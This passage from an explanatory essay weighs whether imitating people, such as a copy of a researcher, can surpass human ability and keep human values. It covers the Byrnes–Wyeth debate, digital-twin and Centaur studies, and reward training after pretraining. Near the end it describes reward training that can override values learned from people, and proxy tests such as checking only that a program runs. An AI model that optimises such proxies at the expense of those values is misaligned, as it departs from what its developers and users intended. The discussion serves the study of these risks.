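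Byrnes gives the example of Joe, who spends a month learning category theory, a branch of mathematics. A language model can imitate Joe at the start of the month, and also at the end, because it was trained on plenty of category theory. But according to Byrnes, it can't imitate Joe's learning in a way that would also work for a field nobody has invented yet.

Byrnes suggests testing this with linear algebra. Researchers would remove the subject, and everything based on it, from a model's training text. They would then put several linear algebra textbooks in its prompt and ask it to develop the ideas further. He predicts that the model would fail, because understanding one concept requires first understanding several others, and the network has only a fixed number of layers to do this before it writes each word.

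One participant in the discussion thought the model could get around the limit by writing notes. If it wrote a clear explanation of matrices, it could start from that explanation when it came to the next concept. Byrnes replied that notes are just another textbook, which the model still has to understand from scratch each time it produces a word. A student is different because she changes as she studies, and eventually a sentence that meant nothing to her makes sense. As far as Byrnes knows, nobody has run an experiment to test this.

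### The comparison with AlphaZero

Byrnes and Wyeth argued about this at length in 2025, using AlphaZero as a test case. AlphaZero improves by playing against itself. It searches ahead to choose its moves, and after the games it adjusts its network to predict the results of the search and the winner.

Byrnes imagined stopping AlphaZero at a chess rating of 2,500, about the level of a grandmaster. Researchers would record its play at every stage on the way there and train an imitation learner on those records. They would then fix the learner's weights and have it keep improving to 3,500. A player with that rating should score about 99.7% against one rated 2,500.

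Byrnes felt sure that this would fail, and Wyeth at first agreed. Byrnes then asked why a copy of a human scientist should do any better, since the scientist also improves through a long learning process that her outputs only partly reveal. Wyeth answered that he had been thinking of current methods. He thought a future imitation learner could succeed if it could play about as many practice games as AlphaZero does, even if it didn't use AlphaZero's training procedure.

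Another participant, Gwern, described how a language model might do this. It could write out a position with an estimate for each move and the positions that might follow, correct its estimates, and train on the corrected version. Byrnes did not dispute the method, but thought Gwern had misunderstood him. Byrnes was arguing only that some system has to update the weights as an AI works, and Gwern's method was one of several that might do so. His objection to Wyeth was that an imitation learner with such a system would be only partly trained by imitation.

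Wyeth replied that imitation could determine how the weights change. In his design, training still rewards the learner only for matching a person over a long period. To match someone who learns, it has to learn as she does, so it acquires a rule for updating itself. Byrnes agreed that this could work in principle if designers could write down a family of learning algorithms that included the person's own, but he doubted that they could search it in practice. The ambitious searches he knew of covered about 100 bits of choices, far less than it takes to describe a whole learning algorithm.

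There is little evidence on either side. Some researchers have trained networks on records of other programs' learning and reported that the networks learned how to learn. Byrnes thinks these networks may only have learned good strategies from the later parts of the records. A participant who offered one such study as a counterexample conceded that its main graph could not show whether the imitator had outperformed everything in its training data.

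Byrnes's argument is persuasive about today's language models with fixed weights but less so about imitation in general, because developers choose to fix the weights, and the imitation objective doesn't require it. One commenter pointed out that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can carry out only about as many learning steps in one pass as it has layers, however it is trained.

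Where the copy's update rule comes from matters more for its values than whether we call the result imitation. Ann's values still govern the changes if the copy revises its beliefs and aims as she would, but they may not if a score decides which changes to keep. Byrnes gives the example of a program that learns the video game Pac-Man from people who are kind to the ghosts. If its designers then let it keep improving by maximising the game score, it will soon stop being kind to them.

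He also argues that a system working alone for a very long time needs some test of which new ideas to keep, or its errors will accumulate. That test would act as an objective and gradually outweigh what the system had learned from people. Another participant replied that people judge new ideas partly by the values they already have, and that designers could keep training the system's character as it learned. Both are possible, but nobody has built a system that would let us compare them.

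### How closely models match particular people

Wyeth's plan needs a copy that stays faithful for years while it works on new problems. Existing simulations of real people are much cruder, and researchers have mostly tested them on surveys.

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues used an AI interviewer to interview 1,052 Americans for two hours each. They then gave each transcript to a language model and had it answer questions as that person. On a standard social survey, the model's answers matched the person's 69% of the time. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated their answers 81% of the time, so the model did about 85% as well as the participants themselves. But a model given only facts such as a person's age, sex and race did 71% as well. Much of the apparent fidelity therefore reflected what similar people tend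 to say.

A later study is more discouraging. Peng, Toubia and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins" of people from their answers to hundreds of questions, then compared the twins with the same people in 19 new studies. The twins were about 75% accurate, no better than simulations based on demographic facts alone. The detailed information did improve the correlation between a twin's answers and its person's, but only to about 0.2, which accounts for about 4% of the differences between people.

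Binz and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025) built Centaur to predict people in general. They further trained a language model on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments. On new participants, its average log loss was 0.44 nats per choice, compared with 0.56 for models psychologists had designed for the particular tasks. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 64% and 57% for the choice the person actually made.

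Critics doubt that Centaur predicts choices by the same process people use to make them. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that it could recall up to 256 digits in a memory test, while people usually manage about seven. Namazova and colleagues (2025) found that Centaur predicts choices well but behaves differently from people when it has to generate a participant's behaviour itself. A copy of a researcher would have to generate behaviour this way, with no real person to supply the previous step.

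These systems differ from what Wyeth proposes because they used no brain recordings and relatively little data on each person. They still show that a model can sound like someone and get most survey answers right while capturing little of what sets that person apart.

### Rewards after imitation

Developers of leading models have mostly got past the limit of human ability by adding a second training stage, which uses rewards, after pretraining. Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with its models, describe a second stage that uses feedback from people and AI systems.

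DeepSeek's January 2025 report on its R1 models shows how much the second stage can add. The company rewarded a pretrained model for correct answers to problems that a computer could check, and gave it no examples of reasoning to copy during this stage. The share of problems the model solved at the first attempt on a mathematics competition for American high-school students rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

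The model's reasoning also became less like human writing, because it mixed languages and was often hard to read. When the researchers added a reward for keeping to one language, the model's performance fell slightly. Plain imitation would have kept the human habit of writing in one language without this tradeoff.

The second stage has also grown. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had used reinforcement learning at the scale of pretraining. DeepSeek reported in December 2025 that the later training of its V3.2 model used more than 10% as much computing as pretraining.

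These models therefore get their values from several places. They learn about values from the people whose writing they predicted, but developers, raters and automatic tests then determine which behaviour is strengthened. A test that checks only whether a program runs is a proxy utility, like the advertised price of Ann's ticket. With β = 0.1 in the KL penalty described earlier, one extra point of reward can turn something people would do once in 10,000 times into something the model does 69% of the time.

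A model's human-sounding answers don't show that it still has the values of the people it copied. Reward training may have preserved, strengthened or replaced those values, and its effect may differ from one value to another. Cohen and Hutter's argument that imitation is probably safe doesn't cover these models, because it relies on training that pushes a system only towards being indistinguishable from people.

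It also changes how to read several of the findings described earlier:

| Finding | How developers trained the system | What it can tell us about imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Maia predicts human chess moves | On human games | Direct evidence |
| Small networks outplay the people they learned from | On human games, then run at low temperature | Direct evidence about averaging |
| Mixtral's model of a teacher fails to rule out silence | On text alone, before the agent's reward training | Direct evidence about the base model |
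| Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes | On text, then further training | Planning may come from either stage |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 favours the coin flip that the Assistant would like | On text, then further training | Little, since the pretrained model lacked the preference |
| Simulated people give survey answers like the originals' | On text, then further training | Errors may come from either stage |

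The last row affects the case against imitation as well as the case for it. Kang and colleagues found that instruction tuning made human replies much less predictable to language models. Digital twins may therefore match people poorly because of training that developers added after imitation, and a pretrained model might match the same people better.
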